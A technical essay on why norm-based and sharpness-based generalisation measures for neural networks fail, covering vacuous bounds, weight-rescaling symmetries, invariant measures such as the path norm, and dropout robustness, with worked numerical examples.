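A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible error. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and that some cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies exponential dependence on depth or layer norms as a frequent cause of vacuous bounds.

These bounds can be defended as a guide to how error varies between networks, even if their numerical values are useless. Bartlett and colleagues use their theorem mainly to decide how to normalise margins, and Neyshabur and colleagues call capacity a crude yardstick, good enough for trends but not for predicting an error rate. A bound that is always 1,000 times too large could still rank networks correctly, but this defence requires the bound to move in the same direction as the error.

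Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that parameter norms and the bounds built on them can grow as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, so differences in confidence could not account for the result. As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The bounds they computed, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce test error by a factor of 2.7 and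 increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

The problem persisted at larger margin thresholds. Measuring weights from their initial values, which had helped to explain the effect of width, did not help here. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches, so the growth depends partly on how the network is trained. But a quantity meant to explain generalisation should not depend so heavily on batch size when test error falls as usual with more data.

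### Memorised noise in a network that generalises

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, which requires a bound to hold for every function in a class at once. They prove that it can fail even for linear classifiers. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, explains the construction. Each input has a few coordinates containing a signal that determines the label, and very many that contain random noise. The signal is the same in all examples with the same label, while the noise is drawn separately for each example.

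Suppose there are 100 noise coordinates for every training example, and each noise vector has length about 1. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the weights contain the signal plus a copy of every training example's noise, with a sign given by its label. Let the signal contribute 0.5 to every margin. A training example also matches its own stored noise, which adds about 1. On a new example, the stored noise adds a random amount of about ±0.1. The typical margins are as follows.

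| Example | From the signal | From stored noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.5 | about 1 | about 1.5 |
| New example | 0.5 | about ±0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | about −1 | about −0.5 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right, but it misclassifies the entire training set once the noise is reversed. The reversed set is just as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for all classifiers in the class on nearly all training sets, so it has to cover this classifier on the reversed set. The classifier's error on that set is 100% and its true error is close to zero, so the bound has to be close to 100%. This remains true even if the class is restricted to classifiers that training produces, all of which have very low test error.

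The example also shows why the norm grows with the number of training examples, n. The stored noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up and the norm grows like √n. This growth cancels the √n in the denominator of a norm-based bound, so the bound stays the same as n increases, even though the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

The same thing can happen in a network. According to the retrospective, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points increasingly well as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, and the network's accuracy on these points was 0%. The decision boundary ran between the spheres except near each training point, where it bulged past both.

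Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to standard PAC-Bayes bounds. However, they do not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes weight decay, an explicit penalty that limits confidence. Their result also concerns only one method of proof, so another kind of argument might still establish a relationship between norm and generalisation.

### Breiman's dilemma

Normalising the margin can also fail when the amount of data is fixed. In 1999, Leo Breiman designed an alternative to AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple classifiers. His alternative produced larger margins across the training data but made more errors on new data. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (Zhu, Huang and Yao, 2018) found a similar effect in image networks.

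They randomly permuted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained five-layer convolutional networks of two sizes, normalising the margins by the product of spectral norms. In the smaller network, with 50 channels (sets of units that scan the image for one feature) and about 93,000 weights, test error began to rise after about 10 passes through the data. The larger normalised margins began to shrink at about the same time, so the right time to stop could be identified from the training data alone. In the larger network, with 400 channels and about 5.8 million weights, test error also began to rise, but all the normalised margins kept improving.

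Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how much the network can represent relative to the difficulty of the data. A small network has to give up some margin on easy examples to fit the mislabelled ones, which shows in its normalised margins. A large network can improve its margins on both. This is consistent with the bound, which also contains a constant for the richness of the whole class of normalised networks. If that constant is large, the bound guarantees little even when the normalised margins are good. Normalising the margin removes the effect of multiplying the weights by a constant, but a sufficiently expressive network can still memorise wrong labels with good normalised margins.

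### How far newer bounds help

Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for a bound that explains generalisation. It should be small, depend on width and depth as the real error does, apply to the network as trained, rise with the share of random labels, and fall with more data at the same rate as the error. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met even the first four. Small bounds existed for altered networks. Their research group, Locus Lab (2019), notes in a summary of the work that Dziugaite and Roy's bound applies to a network with random noise in its weights, and that a later bound by Zhou and colleagues applies to one that is also compressed and retrained.

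Information-theoretic methods measure how much a trained network depends on its particular training examples. According to *Bound to Disagree*, these methods tend to give non-vacuous bounds (below 100% error) for stochastic gradient descent. The bounds either hold only on average or require twice as many examples as training uses and limit the error on the unused half. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) claims non-vacuous bounds for trained networks without modifying them. Such claims remain contentious, and *Bound to Disagree* describes the guarantees that Than and Phan published in 2025 for trained models as vacuous. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* seeks bounds for the individual trained network instead of a whole class. It claims to match the sharpness of earlier results for linearised networks, but a sharper bound can still be vacuous.

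A small bound would not by itself show that the parameter norm explains generalisation. With 10,000 held-out examples, a network's error can be measured to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a bound from the training data is valuable mainly because it might show why the error is low. The non-vacuous bounds above rely on added noise, compression or information about the training examples, so they do little to support the parameter norm as the explanation.

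### Minimum norm and the length of a formula

Another way to justify the norm is to find out what kind of function has a small one. Mingard (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives an exact answer for a small artificial network. Its inputs are zeros and ones, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit represents a clause such as "x₁ and not x₂". A weight of 1 includes an input in the clause, −1 includes its negation, and 0 leaves it out. A suitable bias makes the unit output 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The second layer outputs 1 if any clause is true, and can also reverse this output.

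Every such network corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses joined by "or". Each non-zero weight in the first layer adds one input to a clause and 1 to the squared norm. The smallest squared first-layer norm of any such network that computes a given function is therefore the length of the function's shortest formula in this form, counted in inputs and negated inputs. For example, the function "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" has the formula "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)" and a minimum squared norm of 4.

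Mingard tested the effect of weight decay with seven inputs, training on up to 96 of the 128 possible cases and testing on the rest. Gradient descent cannot directly train discrete weights, so the main experiments used a random search that accepts or rejects small changes. With weight decay, a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. One target was 4-parity, which is true when the number of ones among four chosen inputs is odd. Its shortest formula has eight clauses of four inputs each, giving a length of 32. With weight decay, the network found exactly this formula and reached 100% test accuracy.

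The benefit disappeared for parities of more than four inputs. The shortest formula for 7-parity has length 448, and accuracy on unseen cases fell as training data was added. A smaller example from the thesis shows how this can happen. If the training data for 4-parity contains only the eight cases in which x₁ is 0, the shortest formula that fits them ignores x₁ and computes the parity of the other three inputs. That formula is wrong in all eight remaining cases. A low norm therefore helps when the true function has a short formula, but can be misleading otherwise.

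Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For complex functions, the smallest weight norm with which such a transformer can compute the function is approximately K/log₂K, in suitable units. A non-zero weight cannot be smaller than the precision allows, so the norm limits the number of non-zero weights. Recording the positions of N non-zero weights takes about N log₂N bits, so a million-bit program corresponds to roughly 50,000 of them.

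Both results avoid the scaling problem because dividing all the weights by a large constant would turn them into zeros. Ordinary networks have much finer precision, and their training need not reach the minimum norm. Musat notes that the connection with short programs applies only to the best possible solution under a well-chosen penalty. The two results also differ on parity. A short program can compute the parity of any number of bits, so the looped transformer can do it with a fixed norm. In Mingard's network, the minimum squared norm more than doubles with each extra bit. Which functions have a small norm therefore depends on the architecture, much as Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that simplicity depends on the description language.

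## Weight rescalings that leave the function unchanged

Parameter norms and sharpness are properties of the weights, but generalisation depends only on the function the weights compute. Many weight settings compute the same function and therefore have the same generalisation gap, even if their norms differ a thousandfold.

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes the function, because it changes the logits and therefore the confidence. The normalised margin corrects for this scaling.

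Some rescalings of a ReLU network's weights leave even its confidence unchanged. For positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its output by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then cancels the change before it reaches the next layer. Each hidden unit can have its own value of c, and the normalised margin does not correct for these rescalings.

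### One function at two weight settings

The smallest example has one input x and one hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a. When w and x are positive, the output is a·w·x. Suppose x = 1, the target is 4, and the loss is ½(aw − 4)². The settings w = 8, a = 0.5 and w = 2, a = 2 both give an output of 4 and a loss of zero, and their outputs are also equal for every other input.

| Quantity | w = 8, a = 0.5 | w = 2, a = 2 |
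|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Squared norm | 64.25 | 8 |
| Output divided by squared norm | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Hessian trace | 64.25 | 8 |
| Adaptive Hessian trace (explained below) | 32 | 32 |
| Absolute value of aw | 4 | 4 |

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a common measure of sharpness. At both settings the second derivative is a² with respect to w and w² with respect to a, so in this example the trace equals the squared norm. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight raises the loss by an average of 0.32 at the first setting and 0.04 at the second.

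If the output is a margin, the third row gives the efficiency of each setting. Two circuits can therefore differ in efficiency because of how they distribute their weights between layers, as well as because of what they compute.

### Making any minimum sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling to argue against the idea that flat minima generalise because they are flat. Dividing one layer's weights by c and multiplying the next layer's by c multiplies the second derivatives with respect to the first of these layers by c². Almost any minimum can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. In the example, w = 0.1 and a = 40 still give an output of 4, but the Hessian trace is 1,600.

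Sharpness can also be defined as the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At w = 0.1, a change of 0.1 can reduce w to zero, which makes the network output zero for every input and raises the loss from 0 to 8. At w = a = 2, the largest rise within the same distance is about 0.04.

An older definition, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, equates flatness with the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is zero, so the definition makes all these minima equally flat. In the example, the loss stays below 0.005 as long as aw is between 3.9 and 4.1. The values of a and w that satisfy this form a strip that narrows as w grows, but every tenfold increase in w adds the same area, 0.46, so the total area is infinite.

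Rescaling can also increase the number of sharp directions. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along separate directions. If the Hessian of a deeper network has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, then some rescaling raises at least r − n of those eigenvalues above any chosen value.

Other changes of coordinates have similar effects. If we write a weight θ as η³ and train η instead, the curvature at a minimum at θ = 1 becomes nine times as large, although the network computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the Bayesian and description-length arguments for flat minima. Flatness depends on the coordinates, but the information content in those arguments does not, as long as the prior changes along with the weights.

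These constructions show that networks can generalise well even when sharpness is high, but sharpness may still be informative about the networks that training produces. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge earlier observations that minima that generalise well tend to be flatter.

### Adaptive sharpness

One remedy is to measure each change in a weight relative to the size of that weight, as Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) do with adaptive sharpness in *ASAM*. Ordinary worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a sphere of fixed radius around the solution. Adaptive sharpness replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of large weights and short in the directions of small ones. When a rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it also stretches the ellipsoid by c in that weight's direction. The weights inside the ellipsoid then produce the same functions as before,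 so the largest rise in the loss doesn't change.

The equivalent correction for the Hessian trace multiplies each second derivative by the square of its weight. In the example, this gives w²a² + a²w², which is 32 at both settings. Random noise equal to 10% of each weight raises the loss by 0.16 on average in both cases.

The correction has to account for each unit separately. Units in the same layer can have different values of c, so dividing perturbations by the norm of the whole layer is not enough. Kwon and colleagues scale perturbations either weight by weight or by the norm of each convolution filter, the set of weights that computes one channel.

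The adaptive sharpness paper also adds a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, so the invariance is only approximate for weights smaller than the constant. It treats an earlier measure by Keskar and co-workers as a special case of adaptive sharpness, but that measure adds 1 to each weight's size, and Dinh and colleagues' argument still applies to it.

In Kwon and colleagues' own tests, the rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness.

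### Weight decay and balanced weights

Ordinary training removes part of the freedom that these constructions use. For any w and a,

(w² + a²)/2 = |aw| + (|w| − |a|)²/2.

Rescaling changes only the last term, so weight decay can lower the penalty and leave the loss unchanged by moving the weights towards |w| = |a|, which in the example is w = a = 2. Half the squared norm then equals |aw|, so a penalty of (α/2)(w² + a²) on the weights acts as a penalty of α|aw| on the function. The output that minimises the loss plus this penalty is 4 − α. In a larger ReLU network, weight decay similarly favours equal norms for each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

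In *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) study this penalty on functions in general. A function's representation cost is the smallest squared norm of any weights with which a given architecture computes it. Finding the weights that minimise the loss plus a multiple of their squared norm is equivalent to finding the function that minimises the loss plus the same multiple of its representation cost. For a given architecture, the cost is therefore a complexity measure of the function itself.

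Dai and colleagues calculate this cost for linear networks, which have no activation function. Linear networks with one output can all compute the same functions, provided every input has a path to the output, so only the costs differ. In a fully connected network with two layers, the cost is twice the length of the coefficient vector, which is 10 for both 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 5x₁. In a diagonal network, where each input has its own chain of weights, the cost is twice the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 14 for the first function and 10 for the second. The diagonal network thus favours functions that use few inputs. Convolutional networks favour functions that use few frequencies.

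Skip connections make the relative cost of functions depend on the scale of the output. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear residual network's cost approaches that of its shallowest component when it computes a small multiple of a function, and that of its deepest component when it computes a large multiple. Scaling up the logits to gain confidence can therefore change which functions have a low cost.

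A network with balanced weights can still have a larger norm than another network that computes the same function. For positive x, two hidden units that contribute 5x and −x together compute the same function as one unit that contributes 4x. With balanced weights, the two units have a squared norm of 12, while the single unit has a squared norm of 8. Rescaling cannot remove this difference, because it leaves each unit's contribution unchanged.

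Without weight decay, an imbalance between layers persists. Under gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps), w changes at the rate −ga and a at the rate −gw, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to aw. Both w² and a² change at the rate −2gaw, so w² − a² stays constant. Training from w = 8, a = 0 ends close to w = 8, a = 0.5, while training from w = a = 0.1 ends at w = a = 2.

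Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) note in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that the same conservation law holds for every hidden unit in a ReLU network. Summing over the units of a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of successive layers is also constant. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) cite a series of papers on such laws, beginning with Du and co-workers in 2018.

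Weight decay makes the difference shrink exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.1 and α = 0.0005, it halves about every 6,900 steps. After short training or with a weak penalty, the norm therefore still partly depends on the initial weights.

### Normalisation and attention layers

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's input over a batch of examples, then divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive constant c multiplies both the input and its standard deviation by c, so c cancels without any change to later weights. The norm of these weights therefore carries no information about the function's complexity, and a penalty on it can shrink towards zero without changing the network's confidence.

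Sharpness has the same defect. In *BN-invariant Sharpness Regularizes the Training Model to Better Generalization*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that one can shrink such weights until a perturbation of any fixed radius is large enough to set them to zero, which gives a network with low error a high sharpness. Their alternative measure perturbs the weight vector of each normalised unit in proportion to its length.

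Weight decay still affects training here, because shrinking the weights raises the effective learning rate. Let v be the incoming weights of a normalised unit. The loss does not depend on the length of v, so the gradient is perpendicular to v, and doubling the length halves the gradient. A step with learning rate η therefore turns v by an angle of about ηG/|v|², where G is the size of the gradient when v has length 1. Halving the length of v quadruples this angle, just as quadrupling the learning rate would, so the effective learning rate is η/|v|².

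Each gradient step is perpendicular to v and so lengthens it slightly, while weight decay shortens it. If G stays roughly constant, the two effects balance when |v|⁴ = ηG²/(2α), and v then turns by √(2αη) radians per step. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling α doubles the angle. Weight decay on these weights therefore controls how fast their direction changes. Weight decay limits confidence only through weights whose scale still affects the network's output, such as those of the final layer.

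A transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, have larger symmetries than ReLU layers. An attention head compares positions using a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and in the basic design only the product QKᵀ affects the result. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix M and K by the inverse transpose of M leaves this product unchanged. For a head with 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 free entries, while 64 ReLU units have only 64 rescaling factors. The matrices that produce the head's output can be changed in the same way. Some methods of encoding position restrict the choice of M for queries and keys.

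Because M can mix dimensions, correcting each weight for its own size does not make sharpness invariant in attention layers. Weight decay still penalises the product of Q and K. For a given product, the smallest total squared norm of Q and K is twice the sum of the product's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. This matches Dai and colleagues' formula for two linear layers. Penalising this sum favours products with few nonzero singular values.

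### Measures that rescaling does not change

The path norm extends |aw| to larger networks. A path runs from an input, through one unit in each hidden layer, to an output. In one version, the path norm multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path and adds the products over all paths. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight by c and divides the next by c on every path through that unit, so every product stays the same.

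Lebeurrier and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 10⁵³ paths, but the path norm can be computed without listing them. In a plain ReLU network without biases, it is the sum of the outputs when every weight is replaced by its absolute value and every input is set to 1. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, no logit can exceed the path norm in absolute value.

The bounds in the previous section rely on products of layer norms, which lack this invariance. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units, and all four weights are 2. Each layer has a norm of √8, so the product is 8, and the path norm is also 8. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product of layer norms to 40.4, while the path norm stays at 8. The spectral norms change in the same way. Rescaling both units like this would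 leave the product at 8. The product is invariant when a whole layer shares one factor, but not when units have different factors.

However, the path norm can differ between two weight settings that compute the same function. It is 6 for the units that contribute 5x and −x, and 4 for the single unit that contributes 4x.

The Fisher-Rao norm, which Liang and co-workers introduced in 2019, is unaffected by these rescalings in networks without biases. It measures how strongly the predicted probabilities change when all the weights grow by the same factor. In a homogeneous network with two classes, its square is κ² times the average of m²p(1 − p), where κ is the number of layers, m the margin and p the probability of the correct class. Both m and p depend only on the logits, so all weight settings that compute the same function have the same Fisher-Rao norm.

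Confidence still affects complexity measures that are invariant under rescaling. The next table uses the one-unit network with balanced weights, but aw is now the margin on a two-class example and the loss is cross-entropy.

| Margin | Confidence | Squared norm | Hessian trace | Adaptive trace | Squared Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 4 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 9.2 | 0.091 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
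| 9.2 | 99.99% | 18.4 | 0.0019 | 0.017 | 0.034 |

Greater confidence requires larger weights, but it also moves the network into a region where the cross-entropy is nearly flat. The squared norm therefore rises while the other three measures fall. Training a network for longer could make it appear simpler by those three measures even if its predicted classes never changed. Comparing networks at the same cross-entropy, as Jiang and colleagues did, largely prevents this.

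Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose measuring how unevenly the curvature is distributed. They take the Hessian for one layer, divide its eigenvalues by their sum so that they resemble probabilities, and compute

−(1/(1 − q)) log Σ λᵢ^q,

where the λᵢ are the divided eigenvalues and q is an adjustable order. This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, and it is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Multiplying the whole layer by c divides every eigenvalue by c², which cancels in the division.

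Rescaling a single unit can still change the Rényi sharpness. Suppose a layer's Hessian is diagonal and has two eigenvalues of 1, each belonging to the incoming weight of a different unit. With q = 0.5, the Rényi sharpness is −0.69. Doubling one unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight changes the eigenvalues to 0.25 and 1, which raises the sharpness to −0.59. The measure also does not depend on the overall size of the curvature, so a layer that is extremely sharp in every direction can have the lowest possible value.

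Zhang, Sun and Liu report strong correlations with the generalisation gap, but they show results for whichever q correlated best, which favours their measure. They also cite a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which adaptive sharpness had little or no correlation with generalisation on larger models and datasets.

Rescaling leaves two other measures in this field unchanged. One is the effect of dropping a hidden unit, because the unit's contribution to the next layer is the same whatever its scaling factor c. The other is the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls.

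### Symmetries in generalisation bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the information content of noisy weights, which rescaling can change. In the first example, if the noise on each weight has a standard deviation equal to the weight's size and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the formula from the section on weight decay gives an information content of the squared norm minus 2.4, in natural units. This is 61.9 at w = 8, a = 0.5 but only 5.6 at w = a = 2, although both noisy networks produce the same distribution of functions.

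Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, look for the rescaling that gives the smallest bound. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, they prove that exactly one set of rescaling factors does this. An algorithm that adjusts one hidden unit at a time with an exact formula converges to this set from any starting point. The resulting bound is valid for the original noisy network because rescaling does not change what that network computes.

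Rouchouse and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks for MNIST, with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with about 5.2 million. The information term typically fell to a quarter and the bound to half, which brought some vacuous bounds below 100%. An ideal version would compare distributions of path products, together with the signs of the weights, and would never increase the information term, but they consider it impractical to compute beyond toy cases.

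Such bounds are therefore loose partly because the choice of weights is arbitrary. Accounting for symmetry tightens bounds for a whole class of networks much less. Deng and colleagues study covering numbers, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in a class to within ε. For a network with S parameters, each of limited size, a standard bound grows like ε^(−S) as ε shrinks. If H hidden units or channels allow rescaling, they reduce this to ε^(−(S − H)), and they also divide the bound by the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers. A matching lower bound shows that the exponent S − H cannot in general be smaller.

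They also prove that, for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, rescaling and reordering are the only sufficiently smooth operations that preserve the function at every weight setting. Other changes can still preserve it at particular settings, as with the two units that contribute 5x and −x.

The saving is tiny in a typical wide network. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, S is 78,601 and H is 100, so the exponent falls by 0.13%. At ε = 0.01, rescaling and reordering together reduce the logarithm of the bound by about 0.2%, ignoring constant factors. Such redundancy therefore explains very little of why networks with far more parameters than examples can generalise.

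### Rescaling before training

Rescaled networks compute the same function, but further training can make their functions differ. In the one-unit example, aw changes at a rate proportional to w² + a² under gradient flow. The function therefore changes about eight times as fast at w = 8, a = 0.5 as at w = a = 2, even with the same learning rate and error.

Lebeurrier and colleagues use such rescalings to speed up training. Before training starts, they choose rescaling factors that make it act more like gradient descent on the path products. The calculation takes at most about as long as one pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, rescaled fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes.

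In a convolutional network on the same data, the best test accuracy was 80% with rescaling and 77% without it, although the method does not aim to improve generalisation. A measure invariant to rescaling would have the same value for both networks at the start of training. Such a measure can therefore describe the trained function without predicting which function training will reach.

### Why invariance is not enough

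Rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves the generalisation gap unchanged, so a measure meant to track the gap across all weight settings should not change either. This requirement is easy to meet, but meeting it does not ensure that a measure predicts generalisation. The parameter count, for example, is unaffected by rescaling, but it is also the same whether a network was trained on true labels or memorised random ones.

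A measure that isn't invariant to rescaling can still be useful for comparing networks from similar training runs. Networks that start with similarly balanced weights and train with the same weight decay are unlikely to reach the extreme settings that Dinh and colleagues constructed.

Correcting for rescaling does not guarantee a link between flatness and generalisation either. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalisation in some settings, but in others some of the flattest solutions failed to generalise. Measuring each network at its flattest rescaling would make sharpness invariant, but the flattest solutions overall would still be the flattest under that measure, including those that fail to generalise. In some of these settings,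 algorithms that minimise sharpness still found solutions that generalise, so low sharpness alone cannot explain why those solutions do so.

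## Robustness to dropout as a complexity measure

Dropout is a training technique that can also test a finished network. The test switches off each hidden unit with probability q, repeats this many times, and compares the average training loss with the loss when every unit is on. The rise in loss is the dropout penalty, and a network with a low penalty is robust to dropout. Varma suggested using this robustness in place of the squared parameter norm. The two measures differ most when a network spreads a computation over many units.

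### The penalty for squared loss

Suppose the output f is a sum of contributions from hidden units. On a given input, unit i contributes hᵢ, which is its activation times its outgoing weight. Standard dropout divides the output of each unit it keeps by 1 − q, so that the average output stays the same. The unit therefore contributes hᵢ/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q, and nothing otherwise. The mean of this random contribution is hᵢ, and its variance is

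(1 − q) × (hᵢ/(1 − q))² − hᵢ² = q/(1 − q) × hᵢ².

The units drop out independently, so their variances add. The average squared error of a random quantity is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so for a target y,

average loss with dropout = (f − y)² + q/(1 − q) × Σ hᵢ².

The last term is the dropout penalty, which at q = 0.5 is the sum of the squared contributions. The next table compares three ways of producing an output of 4 from an input of 1. The last column assumes balanced weights, so a unit that contributes h has a squared norm of 2|h|.

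| Hidden units | Dropout penalty at q = 0.5 | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| One unit contributing 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Four units contributing 1 each | 4 | 8 |
| Two units contributing 5 and −1 | 26 | 12 |

Both measures penalise the units that partly cancel each other, but only dropout distinguishes the first two rows. With N equal units, the dropout penalty is 16/N, while the squared norm is 8 for any N. The dropout penalty therefore falls when a computation is spread over more units, while the parameter norm can stay the same. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, prove this invariance for weight decay in two-layer ReLU networks trained on two examples. At the minimum, any part of one hidden unit's contribution can move to another unit without changing the output or the penalty.

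The penalty on a training set is an average over examples, so it depends on whether the units contribute to the same examples or to different ones. Suppose four units each contribute 4 on a different quarter of the examples and nothing on the rest. Every example then depends on a single unit, and the average penalty is 16. If all four units instead contribute 1 on every example, the average penalty is 4. A network that memorises using units specialised to a few examples would therefore have a high penalty, even if it used many units.

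### Rescaling the weights

The penalty depends only on each hidden unit's contribution hᵢ, which stays the same when the unit is rescaled without changing the function. In the one-unit example from the previous section, the unit contributes 4 and the penalty is 16 whether w = 8 and a = 0.5 or w = a = 2.

The same holds in deeper ReLU networks, and Helmbold and Long prove a version for whole layers. If the layers' scaling factors multiply to 1 and the biases change accordingly, rescaling doesn't change the network's output under any dropout mask (a choice of which units to switch off). Each minimum of the average loss under dropout therefore belongs to a continuous family of rescaled networks, so no minimum is isolated.

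Scaling the weights in a way that changes the function also changes the penalty. In four-layer ReLU networks with random weights, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) reports that multiplying the weights by 10 multiplied the output error from failing units by 10⁴. The raw error therefore has the same problem as the raw parameter norm. One solution is to divide the penalty by the squared output. Another, for classifiers, is to measure how much accuracy falls under dropout, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.

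### How dropout limits confidence

Scaling up the logits of a network that fits its training data lowers the ordinary cross-entropy, but it can raise the loss under dropout. For two classes, a mask that gives a training example a margin of m has a loss of log(1 + e^(−sm)) on that example after the logits are scaled by s. As s grows, this loss falls if m is positive, stays at log 2 if m is zero, and eventually grows in proportion to s if m is negative. Scaling up therefore never raises the dropout loss unless some mask reverses the answer on a training example. In that case the best scale is finite, because the loss for that mask grows without limit while the other losses can at best fall to zero.

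Take two hidden units that contribute +3 and −1 to the margin, with q = 0.5, so that dropout doubles the units it keeps. Four masks are equally likely, and their margins are 4 with both units on, 6 with only the first, −2 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The average loss is

¼ [log(1 + e^(−4s)) + log(1 + e^(−6s)) + log(1 + e^(2s)) + log 2].

This is lowest at s ≈ 0.37. Without dropout the margin is then about 0.73, which gives a confidence of 68%. At the original scale, s = 1, the network would be 88% confident, but its average loss under dropout would be higher than if it always output zero.

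| Scale s | Confidence without dropout | Loss without dropout | Average loss with dropout | Dropout penalty | Approximate penalty (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 68% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.03 |

If this were the only training example, the network could reduce its loss by removing the second unit. The limit on confidence would disappear, and the average loss would approach half of log 2, about 0.35, because half of the masks would still switch off the remaining unit. With four units that all support the correct class, only one mask in sixteen switches off all of them, and the loss can fall to 0.043. The limit therefore matters when units that support the wrong class on some examples are needed on others.

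Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove that training a linear classifier with dropout on its input features has a unique finite optimum exactly when every feature sometimes points to the wrong class. The last layer of a deep network is such a classifier, with the last hidden units as its features. If a feature never points to the wrong class, raising its weight cannot increase the loss under any dropout mask, so nothing stops the weight from growing. If every feature is sometimes wrong, then for each feature some mask drops all the others, and a very large weight on that feature causes a very large loss on the examples where it points to the wrong class.

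Dropout limits confidence less reliably than weight decay, which gives a finite optimum for any data. If a classifier uses only one feature, its dropout penalty stays below log 2 however large the weight becomes, while its weight-decay penalty grows without bound.

### An approximation that favours confidence

The exact penalty for cross-entropy is hard to interpret, so theorists often use an approximation. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, study generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They show that for these models the dropout penalty does not depend on the labels. For logistic regression, a second-order approximation of the penalty on one example is

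½ × q/(1 − q) × p(1 − p) × Σ hᵢ²,

where p is the predicted probability of either class. This is half the squared-loss penalty multiplied by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the model becomes confident. The approximation suggests that dropout favours confident predictions as well as small contributions.

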